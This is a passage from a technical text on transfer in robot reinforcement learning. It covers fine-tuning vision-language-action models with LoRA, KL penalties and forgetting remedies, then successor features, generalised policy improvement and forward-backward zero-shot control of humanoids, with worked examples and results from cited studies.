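Domain adaptation aims to reduce the distance between the environments. For a dynamics shift, this means lowering $\epsilon$ by correcting the simulator, or keeping the policy away from states and actions where $\epsilon$ is large. Such corrections generally rely on the support condition, that every transition possible in the target is also possible in the source. For an observation shift, it means reducing the distance between $p$ and $q$, but $\lambda^*$ may rise as that distance falls.

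Multi-task learning reduces uncertainty about what a new environment will be like. When a policy is trained in kitchens, for example, each additional kitchen rules out some of the environments that the earlier ones left possible, so the policy that does best in training comes closer to the one that would do best in a new kitchen. This works only to the extent that the new kitchen resembles the ones used in training.

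Transfer learning with fine-tuning leaves the distance unchanged and is meant to reduce how much target experience the policy needs, as in the step from $\sqrt{SAHK}$ to $\sqrt{C(\mathbb{D})K}$. Demonstrations from the target also directly lower the imitation error there. Unlike unlabelled images, both demonstrations and the returns from practice in the target can show that the right action has changed.

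## Pre-training a policy and fine-tuning it on the target

A team can get a robot arm working in a new kitchen by taking a policy pre-trained on a large dataset and fine-tuning it on a small amount of data from that kitchen. The usual starting point in robotics is now a vision-language-action (VLA) model, a network trained first on images and text from the web and then on robot recordings.

*Qwen-VLA* (Qwen Team, 2026) compares fine-tuning a pre-trained policy with training one from scratch. The team fine-tuned a VLA model of about five billion parameters on demonstrations from ALOHA, a two-armed robot, and trained a network of the same design from scratch. The pre-trained model succeeded in 83.6% of trials on the demonstrated kinds of task, against 48.5% for the model trained from scratch. With unseen colours, objects, positions, backgrounds and instructions, it succeeded in 76.9%, against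 36.2%. Negative transfer is defined by this same comparison, and here the source data clearly helped. The gain was smallest for unseen positions, where success rose from 34.6% to 53.8%.

Fine-tuning depends on the model already having features and skills that the target task needs, such as telling colours apart or closing a gripper on a handle. It also depends on the fine-tuning data not training the model to ignore them, and this condition is easier to violate. For example, if every demonstration in a new kitchen uses a green cup, the network can fit the data perfectly without using colour.

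### Which weights may move

Fine-tuning can change every weight in the network, which gives the most freedom but needs the most memory. The other extreme is to freeze the vision-language network (the backbone) and train only the action head, which turns the backbone's features into motor commands. This keeps the features intact, but they may not suit control. *Generalizable VLA Finetuning via Representation Anchoring and Language-Action Alignment* (Dalal, Patel and colleagues, 2026) compares the options on LIBERO-PRO, a simulated benchmark that rephrases instructions, replaces objects and rearranges them. A half-billion-parameter model succeeded in 43.1% of trials with a frozen backbone and 61.0% with a trainable one.

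Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a compromise. It freezes a weight matrix $W_0$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns and adds the product of two thin matrices:

$$W = W_0 + BA, \qquad B \in \mathbb{R}^{d \times r},\quad A \in \mathbb{R}^{r \times k}.$$

Training changes only $B$ and $A$. The rank $r$ is much smaller than $d$ and $k$, so the adapter can move the layer's output along only $r$ directions. If $d = k = 4096$ and $r = 32$, the frozen matrix has 16.8 million entries and the adapter about 262,000, or 1.6% as many. Adding $BA$ to $W_0$ after training lets the adapted policy run with no more computation than the original.

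### Choosing an objective and holding the policy back

Behaviour cloning and reinforcement learning both adjust the parameters $\theta$ using $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid o)$, the direction that makes action $a$ more likely given observation $o$. They differ in where the actions come from. Cloning takes them from a set $D$ of demonstrations and follows

$$\mathbb{E}_{(o,a)\sim D}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid o)\big].$$

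Reinforcement learning takes them from the policy's own attempts and follows

$$\mathbb{E}_{(o,a)\sim \pi_\theta}\big[A(o,a)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid o)\big],$$

where the advantage $A(o,a)$ is how much better the action turned out than the policy's average from the same situation. The studies below ran their reinforcement learning in simulation.

Either objective can carry the policy far from its starting point. A common way to limit this is a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Poyarkov, Staroverov and Panov (2026), in *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning*, added such a penalty to PPO. Written as a quantity to maximise, the objective is

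$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\delta, 1+\delta)\,\hat{A}_t\big)\Big] - \beta\,\mathbb{E}_o\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid o)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid o)\big)\Big],$$

$$\text{with}\quad \rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid o_t)}.$$

Here $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that collected the latest batch of attempts, $\rho_t$ is the ratio of the action's current probability to its probability under $\pi_{\text{old}}$, and $\hat{A}_t$ is the estimated advantage. With $\delta = 0.2$, the objective stops rewarding increases in a good action's probability once the action is 20% more likely than it was under $\pi_{\text{old}}$. Because the objective uses the smaller of the two terms, clipping can limit the reward for a beneficial change but never reduces the penalty for a harmful one.

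The clip limits the step from one batch to the next, and many small steps can still add up to a long way. The KL term measures the distance from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ that stays fixed:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta) = \sum_a \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid o)\,\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid o)}{\pi_\theta(a \mid o)}.$$

Suppose the reference policy grips a cup by the handle 90% of the time and by the rim 10%. If fine-tuning moves this to an even split, the divergence is 0.37. If it reverses the two percentages, the divergence is 1.76. Multiplying the divergence by the coefficient $\beta$ gives the penalty in units of advantage. Poyarkov and colleagues used a cloned policy as the reference and held $\beta$ at 0.6 for 100,000 steps, then lowered it to zero over the next 200,000, so the penalty guided early learning and left the policy free later on.

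### Forgetting the later stages of a task

The KL penalty averages over observations from the current batch, so it protects old behaviour only in situations that the policy still reaches. *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024) describes a kind of catastrophic forgetting (the loss of earlier abilities during new training) that makes this limitation important.

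Suppose the pre-trained arm can rack cups, but in the new kitchen they sit behind a cupboard door that it cannot yet open. Early in fine-tuning, every episode ends at the door. The arm gets no data from racking cups, but training keeps changing the weights that the two skills share. By the time the arm can open the door, it may no longer be able to rack a cup. In supervised learning, a fixed dataset can include every stage of the task from the start, whereas in reinforcement learning the policy only gets data from the stages it can already reach.

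Wołczyk and colleagues studied this forgetting in NetHack and Montezuma's Revenge, two games with long sequences of obstacles, and found it to be common and often catastrophic. Standard methods for retaining knowledge reduced the forgetting, and in one NetHack scenario they raised the best score for a neural network from about 5,000 points to over 10,000.

In the kitchen, a cloning loss on old demonstrations would keep training the racking skill even while the arm is stuck at the door, because the demonstrations include racking. Poyarkov and colleagues also tried PPO with a cloning loss, which achieved 74% success under changed conditions, slightly below the 77% with the KL penalty. But their task was a single pick-and-place movement, so the policy had few late stages to forget.

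### Imitation and reinforcement learning on the same model

*What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) compares cloning and reinforcement learning fairly cleanly, because both methods train a rank-32 LoRA adapter on the same model. That model is OpenVLA, an open VLA model built on a seven-billion-parameter language model. The task was to put an object on a plate in simulation, with 16 training objects, 16 table surfaces and random positions. For cloning, a motion planner supplied up to 64,000 demonstrations. Performance levelled off at about 16,000, so the comparison uses the policy trained on that many. The reinforcement learning method, PPO, started from a version of OpenVLA warmed up on 140 demonstrations, with a reward of 0.1 for holding the right object and 1 for placing it.

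| Test condition | Cloning (% success) | PPO (% success) |
|---|---|---|
| Training conditions | 78.1 | 93.8 |
| Unseen table surface | 71.9 | 84.4 |
| Strong image disturbance | 50.5 | 66.7 |
| Unseen object | 45.3 | 71.4 |
| New wording of the instruction | 67.2 | 89.1 |
| Unseen starting pose of the arm | 33.9 | 79.7 |
| Object moved during the episode | 28.6 | 74.5 |

The PPO policy outperformed the cloned policy in every condition, but part of its lead already existed in the training conditions. On unseen tables, both policies kept about 90% of their original success rate, so reinforcement learning did not make the policy notably more robust to that visual change. From an unseen starting pose, the cloned policy kept 43% of its original success rate and the PPO policy kept 85%.

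The likely reason is that the demonstrations came from a motion planner and contained no failed grasps, which is the kind of gap DAgger was designed to fill. Liu and colleagues observed that the PPO policy had learned to recover from failed grasps, while the cloned policy carried on despite errors in position. The comparison may therefore underrate cloning, since human demonstrations would contain some corrections, and adding noise to the planner's actions would have produced more.

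Cloning also does better when training stops earlier. Poyarkov and colleagues repeated the experiment with 2,000 demonstrations and 7,500 training steps instead of 16,000 and 60,000. Their cloned policy succeeded in 82% of trials under training conditions and 62% under changed ones, compared with about 78% and 55% for the published version. Their PPO policy, trained by reinforcement learning for two million steps, still did better, at 92% and 77%.

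The KL penalty helped PPO learn in fewer steps. After one million steps, the penalised policy had reached 93% and 77%, while plain PPO was at 75% and 64%. Simply starting PPO from the cloned policy worked less well than the penalty, reaching 87% and 69%. On the tests that changed positions and poses, it reached only 51%, compared with 79% for the penalised policy. Poyarkov and colleagues suggest that an adapter is harder to change once it has closely fitted the demonstrations.

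A penalty of $\beta = 0.1$ gave 68% and 52%, worse than no penalty. There is no obvious reason why a weak pull towards a decent policy would hurt performance. Some settings had only one or two training runs, so chance may explain the result, and small differences in this study are weak evidence.

A later experiment found almost no benefit of this kind. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026) applied PPO to π0.5, another VLA model, after imitation on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks, with rewards for success on the training instructions and scenes. On tests that swapped things in the scene or changed the task, success stayed within four points of its level before PPO. The paper's remedy, a change to the imitation data and loss, kept an advantage after PPO, although PPO narrowed it on the long tasks.

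Differences in the training scenes probably explain much of the disagreement. Liu and colleagues varied the objects, surfaces and positions, so a policy that repeated one memorised motion would have received little reward. In a scene where the right object is always in the same place, repeating the motion earns full reward, and more trials do not train the policy to use the instruction. The tests differed too. PPO's largest gains in Liu and colleagues' study came from correcting movements, while a changed task tests whether the policy uses the instruction.

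### How much the model forgets

Studies of forgetting in VLA models seem to contradict each other. In *Simple Recipe Works*, Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026) found almost no forgetting when they trained OpenVLA-OFT, a seven-billion-parameter model, on one LIBERO task after another with no access to earlier tasks. They used a rank-32 LoRA adapter and GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that scores each attempt against others in the same group.

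On the LIBERO tasks that test spatial relations, average success rose from 56.9% to 81.2%. Success on a task fell by only 0.3 points on average as training moved on to others. Average success on held-out tasks rose from 51.5% to 57.1%. Training on all the tasks together gave 85.8%, and extra episodes on the weakest task closed this 4.6-point gap.

Methods designed to prevent forgetting mostly hindered performance. Elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks, reached only 66.1% because it also slowed learning. The basic result held with different cameras and lighting, with two other VLA models, and over a sequence of 30 tasks.

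Hu and colleagues then removed one ingredient at a time:

| Version | Final success on trained tasks | Average loss on earlier tasks | Success on held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full recipe | 81.2% | 0.3 points | 57.1% |
| Cloning instead of reinforcement learning | 29.9% | 78.7 points | 1.1% |
| All weights trainable, no LoRA | 7.3% | 40.9 points | 0.0% |
| Network of 12 million parameters | 13.1% | 11.4 points | 0.0% |

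The small network's 11.4-point drop looks mild only because its success rate was already low. It had started at about 67% and lost its pre-trained abilities during training.

Their explanation for the first ablation follows from the two gradients above. Cloning raises the probability of the demonstrated action, however unlikely it was before. If the demonstrator grips cups from below and the pre-trained policy never does, cloning forces a large change. Reinforcement learning can only reweight actions that the policy already tries, so it shifts the balance between gripping the handle and gripping the rim, and the policy moves away from the original gradually. This explanation is incomplete, because reinforcement learning without LoRA also caused forgetting.

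Low rank does not fully explain LoRA's effect either. A rank-512 adapter's weight changes had about the same average effective rank as those from full fine-tuning (303 against 325), yet the adapter lost 0.6 points on earlier tasks while full fine-tuning lost 40.9. Full fine-tuning spread its changes far less evenly across layers. Its changes were also about ten times larger by one measure of total size, so smaller steps might have prevented some of the forgetting.

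On model size, Hu and colleagues point out that two random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular, so a large network has more room to change without disturbing old skills. They estimated how strongly the new task's gradient pointed in directions that mattered to the pre-training tasks. On a scale from 0 to 1, the large model scored 0.02 and the small one 0.16. The comparison is only suggestive because they scaled each network's values by that network's own largest value.

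*Qwen-VLA* supports the same conclusion. After supervised fine-tuning on many tasks, the Qwen Team ran PPO in a single simulator, SimplerEnv, where success rose from 70.8% to 73.7%. On other benchmarks, changes ranged from a 0.2-point fall on a set of two-armed tasks to a 0.9-point rise on tasks with moving objects. Most of these changes are too small to distinguish from noise, though the team describes them as mild positive transfer. PPO also changed performance little in SimplerEnv itself, and a stage that changes a policy so slightly is less likely to damage it.

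Studies of cloning report that vision-language models trained this way lose much of their ability to answer questions about images. When Dalal and colleagues trained a half-billion-parameter model to clone robot demonstrations, it lost 94% of its accuracy on such questions within 10,000 steps, even with a LoRA adapter. Aissi, Sigaud and colleagues (2026), in *Bring Back Language to Actions*, compared π0.5 with PaliGemma, the three-billion-parameter vision-language model it was built on. Accuracy on a standard set of visual questions was 53.8% for PaliGemma and 8.2% for π0.5, although π0.5's training had included language tasks.

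These findings conflict less than they appear to:

| Study | Starting model | Fine-tuning | Measured change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | 7B VLA model | GRPO with LoRA, one task at a time | Earlier robot tasks: −0.3 points |
| Hu and colleagues | 7B VLA model | Cloning, one task at a time | Earlier robot tasks: −78.7 points |
| *Qwen-VLA* | 5B VLA model | PPO in one simulator | Other robot benchmarks: −0.2 to +0.9 points |
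| Dalal and colleagues | 0.5B vision-language model | Cloning with LoRA | Visual questions: 94% of accuracy lost |
| Aissi and colleagues | 3B vision-language model | Training on robot demonstrations | Visual questions: 53.8% to 8.2% |

The studies that found little forgetting used reinforcement learning on models that could already control a robot. The image-question studies started from models that had never produced an action, so training had to change them much more. They also measured how well the models answered questions about images, not how well they performed robot tasks. π0.5 answers few visual questions correctly and still succeeds in 88% to 96% of trials on three groups of LIBERO tasks, so a policy can lose most of its language ability and keep its motor skills. The closest to a direct test is the behavior cloning ablation by Hu and colleagues, which kept the model and the adapter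 and measured robot tasks. It shows that a large model and LoRA do not prevent forgetting when the model is trained on demonstrations of one task at a time.

### The green mug

The harm from forgetting seldom shows up on the fine-tuned task itself. Dalal and colleagues trained a physical arm to pick up a green mug, then put a green and a pink mug on the table and asked for the pink one. The cloned policy still picked up the green mug in 90% of trials. On LIBERO-PRO, a cloned policy succeeded in about 90% of trials with rephrased instructions or replaced objects, but in only 2.3% when the objects had changed places. It mostly replayed the motion from training.

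Lin, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *FIBERTUNE*, give a simple account of how this happens. Let $r$ be the policy's averaged visual features, $h(r)$ the action it computes from them, and $J$ the matrix of derivatives of the action with respect to the features. For a small change $\Delta r$,

$$h(r + \Delta r) \approx h(r) + J\,\Delta r.$$

When $J\,\Delta r = 0$, the action and the cloning loss stay the same. If a green and a pink mug in the same place require the same movement, the difference in $r$ between them can be such a $\Delta r$. The loss then doesn't penalize erasing the colour feature, so training can erase it while changing other things. A test with only a green mug would not reveal the erasure.

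A team that measures only success on its own task may therefore stop training at the wrong time. Running a small set of trials with altered objects, layouts and instructions at several points during fine-tuning would show when the policy starts to lose abilities it may need later in the new kitchen.

### Anchoring the features

The method of Dalal and colleagues, Anchor-Align, keeps a frozen copy of the vision-language model and runs it on the same images and instructions during training. It penalises the squared difference between the two networks' features, averaged over all layers, all image and text positions $i$ and all feature dimensions $j$:

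$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{anchor}} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{u=1}^{L}\frac{1}{Nd}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{d}\big(H_u[i,j]-H^{\text{frozen}}_u[i,j]\big)^2,$$

where $L$ is the number of layers, $N$ the number of positions and $d$ the number of dimensions. The KL penalty constrains which actions the policy chooses. This one constrains the features behind them, including those that make no difference to the current action.

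A second loss, alignment, trains the backbone to predict which of six words, such as "left" or "up", describes each demonstrated movement, given the same observation. The total loss is a weighted sum of the cloning, anchoring and alignment losses.

On LIBERO-PRO, plain cloning succeeded in 61.0% of trials, anchoring alone in 68.1%, alignment alone in 65.9%, and both together in 71.9%. The combined method kept about 65% of the original accuracy on image questions. When Dalal and colleagues shuffled the six words, so that "forward" might label a movement to the right, success fell to 61.4% even with anchoring. The wrong words seem to have cancelled the gain from anchoring, so predicting just any label for each movement was evidently not enough.

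With both losses, the physical arm picked up the pink mug in all 20 trials but placed it on the plate in only 40% of them. In LIBERO-PRO tests where objects changed places, success rose from 2.3% to only 22.6%. Anchoring can preserve the features for colour and position, but the policy has to learn to use them, and the demonstrations may provide little training signal for this.

FIBERTUNE protects a narrower set of features. During training, a linear model estimates which feature directions predict the action. The method removes those directions and aligns what remains with the features of a frozen vision model. Another term keeps the remaining features from collapsing into a few dimensions. On a physical arm that had trained with three colours of block, success over 128 trials rose from 72.7% to 78.1%. With a green block, a colour absent from training, it rose from 15 successes in 32 trials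 to 20. Lin and colleagues call this second gain only suggestive.

A more common remedy is to include ordinary image-and-text data in the fine-tuning. The evidence is mixed. In tests by Dalal and colleagues, a policy trained this way scored 0% when objects changed places. The Qwen Team found that such data raised success from 51.1% to 56.0% on kitchen tasks and from 81.8% to 86.4% on two-armed tasks, but had almost no effect on two simpler benchmarks. The Qwen Team's benchmarks tested less directly for memorised layouts, so both results may hold.

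### Merging the old weights back in

Anchoring has to happen during training. For a policy that has already forgotten, Aissi and colleagues combine its weights with those of the original vision-language model. In each layer, they subtract the old weight matrix from the new one and split the difference with a singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of simple components ordered by size. The merged layer is

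$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_{\text{VLM}} + \sum_k \alpha_k\,\sigma_k\,u_k v_k^{\top},$$

where $\sigma_k$ is the size of component $k$, and $u_k$ and $v_k$ are the directions that define it. If every $\alpha_k$ is 0, the layer is the old vision-language model's; if every one is 1, it is the robot policy's. Training adjusts only these coefficients, about 380,000 of them for a three-billion-parameter network. It rewards good image captions and correct actions, and KL terms penalise departures from each of the two source models.

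For π0.5, merging raised accuracy on visual questions from 8.2% to 48.7%, close to the original model's 53.8%. Success rose from 88% to 89.3% on the first group of LIBERO tasks, but fell from 90% to 88.1% on the second and from 96% to 93.3% on the third. π0-FAST, a related model that outputs its actions as text-like tokens, recovered to only 28.9% on visual questions, and its success rate fell by about nine percentage points on each group of robot tasks. Aissi and colleagues suspect that sharing one output for words and actions makes the two harder to separate.

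Simply averaging the robot policy's weights with the old model's works poorly. With 70% of the weight on the robot policy, the merged model succeeded on no robot tasks, and with 90%, its success rates were between 5% and 17%. Learning one coefficient per layer did no better. Keeping only the 16 largest components of each layer's weight change recovered most of the language ability, but robot success stayed at zero and passed 90% only with 1,024 components.

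That last result differs from the reinforcement learning studies, where a rank-32 adapter is enough, because the tasks are different. Turning a vision-language model into a robot policy means teaching it to produce actions, while the adapters improved policies that could already act. Hu and colleagues also point out that success or failure carries about one bit of information per episode, so the adapter has much less to store.

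Merging can lower performance when there is little forgetting to undo. Hu and colleagues tested a method that merges old and new weights as each task arrives, and it reached 66.0% on the spatial tasks, compared with 81.2% for plain sequential training. Aissi and colleagues fitted their coefficients on LIBERO data and reported robot success on standard simulated tasks, without altered scenes or a physical robot. Their merged policy can describe a scene again, but nobody has yet tested whether it would pick up the pink mug.

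## Transfer when only the reward changes

Fine-tuning takes new data and more training for every new task. A robot can avoid most of that cost when it stays in the same environment and only the reward changes, because its old experience still shows correctly what each action leads to. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, built a method on two assumptions. The dynamics stay the same, and the reward for each transition is a weighted sum of $d$ known features:

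$$r(s,a,s') = \phi(s,a,s')^{\top} w.$$

The features $\phi$ describe what happened, and the weights $w$ set how much each event is worth. For a robot arm that clears a counter, one feature could be 1 when a cup lands in the rack, and another could be 1 when a plate does. Each choice of $w$ defines a task. The weights $(1, 0)$ reward only cups, while $(1, -1)$ also penalise plates.

### Values as dot products

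The action value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected discounted return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following policy $\pi$ afterwards. Since $w$ is the same at every step, it can move outside the sum:

$$Q^{\pi}_w(s,a) = \mathbb{E}^{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t \phi_t^{\top} w\Big] = \psi^{\pi}(s,a)^{\top} w, \qquad \psi^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}^{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t \phi_t \,\Big|\, s_0=s,\ a_0=a\Big].$$

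The vector $\psi^\pi$ holds the successor features, the expected discounted total of each feature under the policy. It depends on the policy and the dynamics but not on $w$. The old policy's value on a new task is therefore the dot product of the stored $\psi^\pi$ and the new task's $w$.

Successor features satisfy the same recursion as ordinary value functions, with each feature in place of the reward, so standard value-learning algorithms can learn them. If the reward weights for the new task are unknown, the robot can estimate them by regressing sampled rewards on the features.

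Generalised policy improvement (GPI) turns these values into a new policy. In each state, it takes the action that is best according to any of the old policies:

$$\pi(s) \in \arg\max_a \max_i \psi^{\pi_i}(s,a)^{\top} w.$$

### One cup and one plate

Suppose the counter holds one cup and one plate, racking either takes one step, and $\gamma = 0.9$. The arm has two old policies, one that racks the cup and then waits, and one that racks the plate and then waits. In the new task a plate is worth twice as much as a cup, so $w = (1, 2)$.

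If the arm racks the plate first and then follows the cup policy, the plate counts in full and the cup counts one step later. The successor features are $(0.9, 1)$, and the value is $0.9 \times 1 + 1 \times 2 = 2.9$. The other values follow in the same way:

| First action | $\psi$ if the cup policy follows | Value | $\psi$ if the plate policy follows | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rack the cup | (1, 0) | 1.0 | (1, 0.9) | 2.8 |
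| Rack the plate | (0.9, 1) | **2.9** | (0, 1) | 2.0 |
| Wait | (0.9, 0) | 0.9 | (0, 0.9) | 1.8 |

After the arm racks the plate, only the cup is left. The best action is now to rack the cup, which brings the total return to 2.9, the most any policy could earn here. The cup policy alone would have earned 1, and the plate policy alone would have earned 2.

GPI can still miss a reward, because each value assumes that the arm returns to an old policy after one action. Suppose a new task rewards taking a saucer out of a closed cupboard, and no old policy ever takes saucers out. Opening the cupboard then has a value of zero, so GPI does not favor that action.

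### The guarantee

Barreto and colleagues proved that if every estimated value is within $\epsilon$ of the true one, the GPI policy falls short of the best old policy by at most $2\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$, from any state. They also bounded its distance from the best possible policy for the new task. If the old policies are optimal for the weights $w_1, \dots, w_n$, then

$$Q^{*}_w(s,a) - Q^{\pi}_w(s,a) \le \frac{2}{1-\gamma}\Big(\phi_{\max}\min_j \lVert w - w_j\rVert + \epsilon\Big),$$

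where $\phi_{\max}$ is the greatest length of a feature vector.

The distance term follows from the same reasoning as the simulation lemma, applied to rewards that differ by at most $\phi_{\max}\lVert w - w_j\rVert$ per step. This bounds how much worse the old policy for $w_j$ can be than the best policy on the new task. With exact values, GPI does at least as well as that old policy.

The bound is loose. In the example, the nearest old task is $\sqrt{2}$ away, so the bound allows a loss of about 28, even though no policy can achieve a return above 2.9 in the new task. The actual loss is zero. The bound is informative only when an old task is very close to the new one.

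Barreto and colleagues ran a simulated agent through 250 navigation tasks in which the values of three kinds of object changed from task to task. GPI earned more than twice the average return of a method that reuses whole old policies, which earned about twice as much as plain Q-learning. A version of GPI that learned its features from the first 20 tasks also did well.

They then trained a simulated two-joint arm to reach four targets, and it also improved on eight targets it had never practised. But the features were the negative distances to all 12 targets, so the researchers had already built the test tasks into them. For most robots, nobody has a list of future tasks to build in.

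### Learning the features without rewards

Forward-backward (FB) representations, which Ahmed Touati and Yann Ollivier introduced in 2021, learn the features from data that contain no rewards. They start from the successor measure $M^\pi(s' \mid s,a)$, the expected discounted number of future visits to each state $s'$. The value of a policy for any reward $r(s')$ is the sum of $M^\pi(s' \mid s,a)\,r(s')$ over all states. A robot has far too many states to store this measure, so two networks, $F$ and $B$, approximate it with vectors of length $d$:

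$$M^{\pi_z}(s' \mid s,a) \approx F(s,a,z)^{\top} B(s')\,\rho(s').$$

Here $\rho$ is the distribution of states in the training data, and $z$ is a vector that selects one policy from a continuous family. Putting this into the sum gives

$$Q^{\pi_z}_r(s,a) \approx F(s,a,z)^{\top} z_r, \qquad z_r = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho}\big[B(s)\,r(s)\big].$$

So $F$ corresponds to the successor features, and $z_r$ to the weights. Training also makes each policy $\pi_z$ choose the action with the highest $F(s,a,z)^{\top}z$, which makes it the right policy for the reward that $z$ encodes.

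During training, the algorithm draws a random $z$, a recorded transition and an unrelated recorded state. It adjusts the networks so that the predicted visits to that state equal the chance of arriving there next plus $\gamma$ times the visits predicted from the next state. To set a task after training, a user scores a sample of recorded states with the new reward and averages $B(s)\,r(s)$ over them to get $z$. For a target pose $g$, the prompt is $z = B(g)$. Researchers call this zero-shot reinforcement learning because the robot gets a policy for a new reward without further training. The pre-trained model is called a behavioural foundation model.

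### Results on humanoids

Meta Motivo is a model of this kind for a simulated human body. Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models*, trained it with about 29 hours of motion capture. The recordings contain no actions to clone, so a second network learns to distinguish the policy's states from the recorded ones. The policy receives extra reward for movement that this network classifies as recorded.

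On 45 reward functions, Meta Motivo averaged 61% of the score of TD3, a standard algorithm trained from scratch on each one. A larger version with 288 million parameters reached 72%. The original model also tracked 83% of the motions held out from training but reached only 48% of target poses, against 98% for TD3.

Meta Motivo's reward scores probably understate its usefulness. Fifty human evaluators found Meta Motivo and TD3 about equally successful at the reward tasks, but judged Meta Motivo's movements more human-like in 83% of comparisons and TD3's in 4%. A reward for moving forward doesn't specify how to move, which Meta Motivo learned from motion capture data. Meta Motivo also took only about 12 seconds to score the states, find $z$ and run a 300-step episode. A planner with access to the true simulator scored 18% higher but took at least 30 minutes.

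Li, Luo and colleagues (2025) applied the approach to a physical robot, the 29-joint Unitree G1, in *BFM-Zero*. They trained the policy in a simulator with randomised masses and friction, and gave it a history of observations because the robot cannot sense its full state. Given different reward functions, this single policy made the robot walk at commanded speeds, raise its arms, sit and crouch. Adding two rewards together made it walk backwards with its arms raised.

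Those tests on the robot were qualitative, and the numbers come from simulation. Compared with an idealised version that saw the full state and had no randomisation, BFM-Zero did 2.5% worse at tracking motions, 10.7% worse at reaching poses and 25.9% worse on rewards. Li and colleagues attribute the drop on rewards partly to sparse rewards, which magnify small errors. They also suspect that computing $z_r$ from a random sample of states contributes. For one of two rewards they examined closely, a few samples produced very poor policies.

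There is little independent evidence on BFM-Zero's reward prompts. Gao, Yan and colleagues (2026) compared BFM-Zero with other models in *Benchmarking Behavioral Steerability in Behavior Foundation Models*, but tested it only on following given trajectories.

### Rewards outside the span

The features can express only rewards that are weighted sums of them, a set called their span. *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) notes that least-squares regression recovers a reward inside the span exactly and that the resulting policy is optimal. For any other reward, the regression finds the nearest one in the span, and the robot optimises that instead.

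In the kitchen example, suppose a new owner gives $+1$ for each cup racked upside down and $-1$ for each one racked upright. The cup feature is 1 in both cases. If the data contain equal numbers of each, the best weight for that feature is 0, so the arm gets no estimated reward for racking cups and has no incentive to do it.

Learned features make this less likely but cannot rule it out. In *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?*, Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026) proved that an exact FB representation needs at least as many dimensions as there are state-action pairs. With continuous states that number is infinite, so a larger network does not help. With fewer dimensions, the error in the predicted value is arbitrarily large for some rewards. The theorem does not show that people care about such rewards, and the humanoid results suggest that many useful rewards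 lie close enough to the span.

Zheng and colleagues found a second problem, in training. $F$ depends on the policies and the policies depend on $F$, so the standard proof of convergence fails. In a toy problem with three states and three actions, FB still had a clear error after 100,000 training steps. Their simpler variant learns the successor measure of only the policy that collected the data, then improves on that policy once for each reward. On the same problem, its errors fell below one ten-millionth, though they were measured against its own, easier target.

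Across ten simulated domains, the variant improved average zero-shot performance by 24%, but the gain was uneven. The score rose from 246 to 645 on a four-legged robot and fell from 400 to 379 on a two-legged walker. One round of improvement is also not enough for some tasks, much as GPI fails when a task requires several new actions in a row.

### Behaviour missing from the data

Even a reward inside the span won't produce the behaviour it requires if the data never covered that behaviour. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Jeen, 2025) lists this first among the obstacles to practical use, because real datasets are small and homogeneous. Meta Motivo struggles with movements on the ground, which are very different from those in its motion capture data. Its observations also include only its own body, so no reward can make it pick up a cup.

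Letting the robot gather its own data does not always solve the problem. In *Maximum Entropy Behavior Exploration for Sim2Real Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Armengol Urpí and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated four-legged robot that explored by following random values of $z$. The data became less varied over time and performance fell. Adding a penalty for unnatural movement stopped the robot from dragging its feet but reduced exploration further, probably because standing still was penalized least.

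Their remedy is to practise the behaviours that are rarest in the data so far. This improved performance on the simulated tasks, and the policies then ran on a physical robot without fine-tuning or motion capture.

Varied data alone may not be enough either. When Tirinzoni and colleagues trained an FB model on a fixed copy of all 30 million transitions that Meta Motivo had collected, it did substantially worse than Meta Motivo. A model that trains on fixed data cannot try an action whose value it has overestimated.

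### When the dynamics change too

Successor features are predictions under the old dynamics. If a new glaze makes half the cups slip, the stored vectors still predict that every cup will be racked, and changing the reward weights $w$ cannot, in general, correct that error.

Domain randomisation gives BFM-Zero some tolerance to changes in physics, and its scores changed by less than 7% in a different simulator. But with a 4 kg weight fixed to its torso, the physical robot lost its balance while standing on one leg and hit something within five seconds. Li and colleagues then searched for a better $z$ without changing the network, and the robot balanced for more than 15 seconds. *Fast Adaptation with Behavioral Foundation Models* (2025) reports gains of 10–40% from similar searches over a few tens of episodes, though those searches aimed to correct errors in the zero-shot policy.

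A more direct approach also describes the dynamics with features. In *Robust Successor Features*, Nikulski, Jonsson and colleagues (2026) assume that transition probabilities are a weighted sum of known features, and that each environment has its own weights $p$. They extend the bound of Barreto and colleagues with terms that grow with the distance between the old and new $p$ and are zero when the dynamics match. On unseen combinations of reward and dynamics in a grid world, their method reached 93.6% policy accuracy, compared with 86.7% for ordinary successor features. It is unclear how a robot would get suitable dynamics features for something as complicated as a slipping cup.

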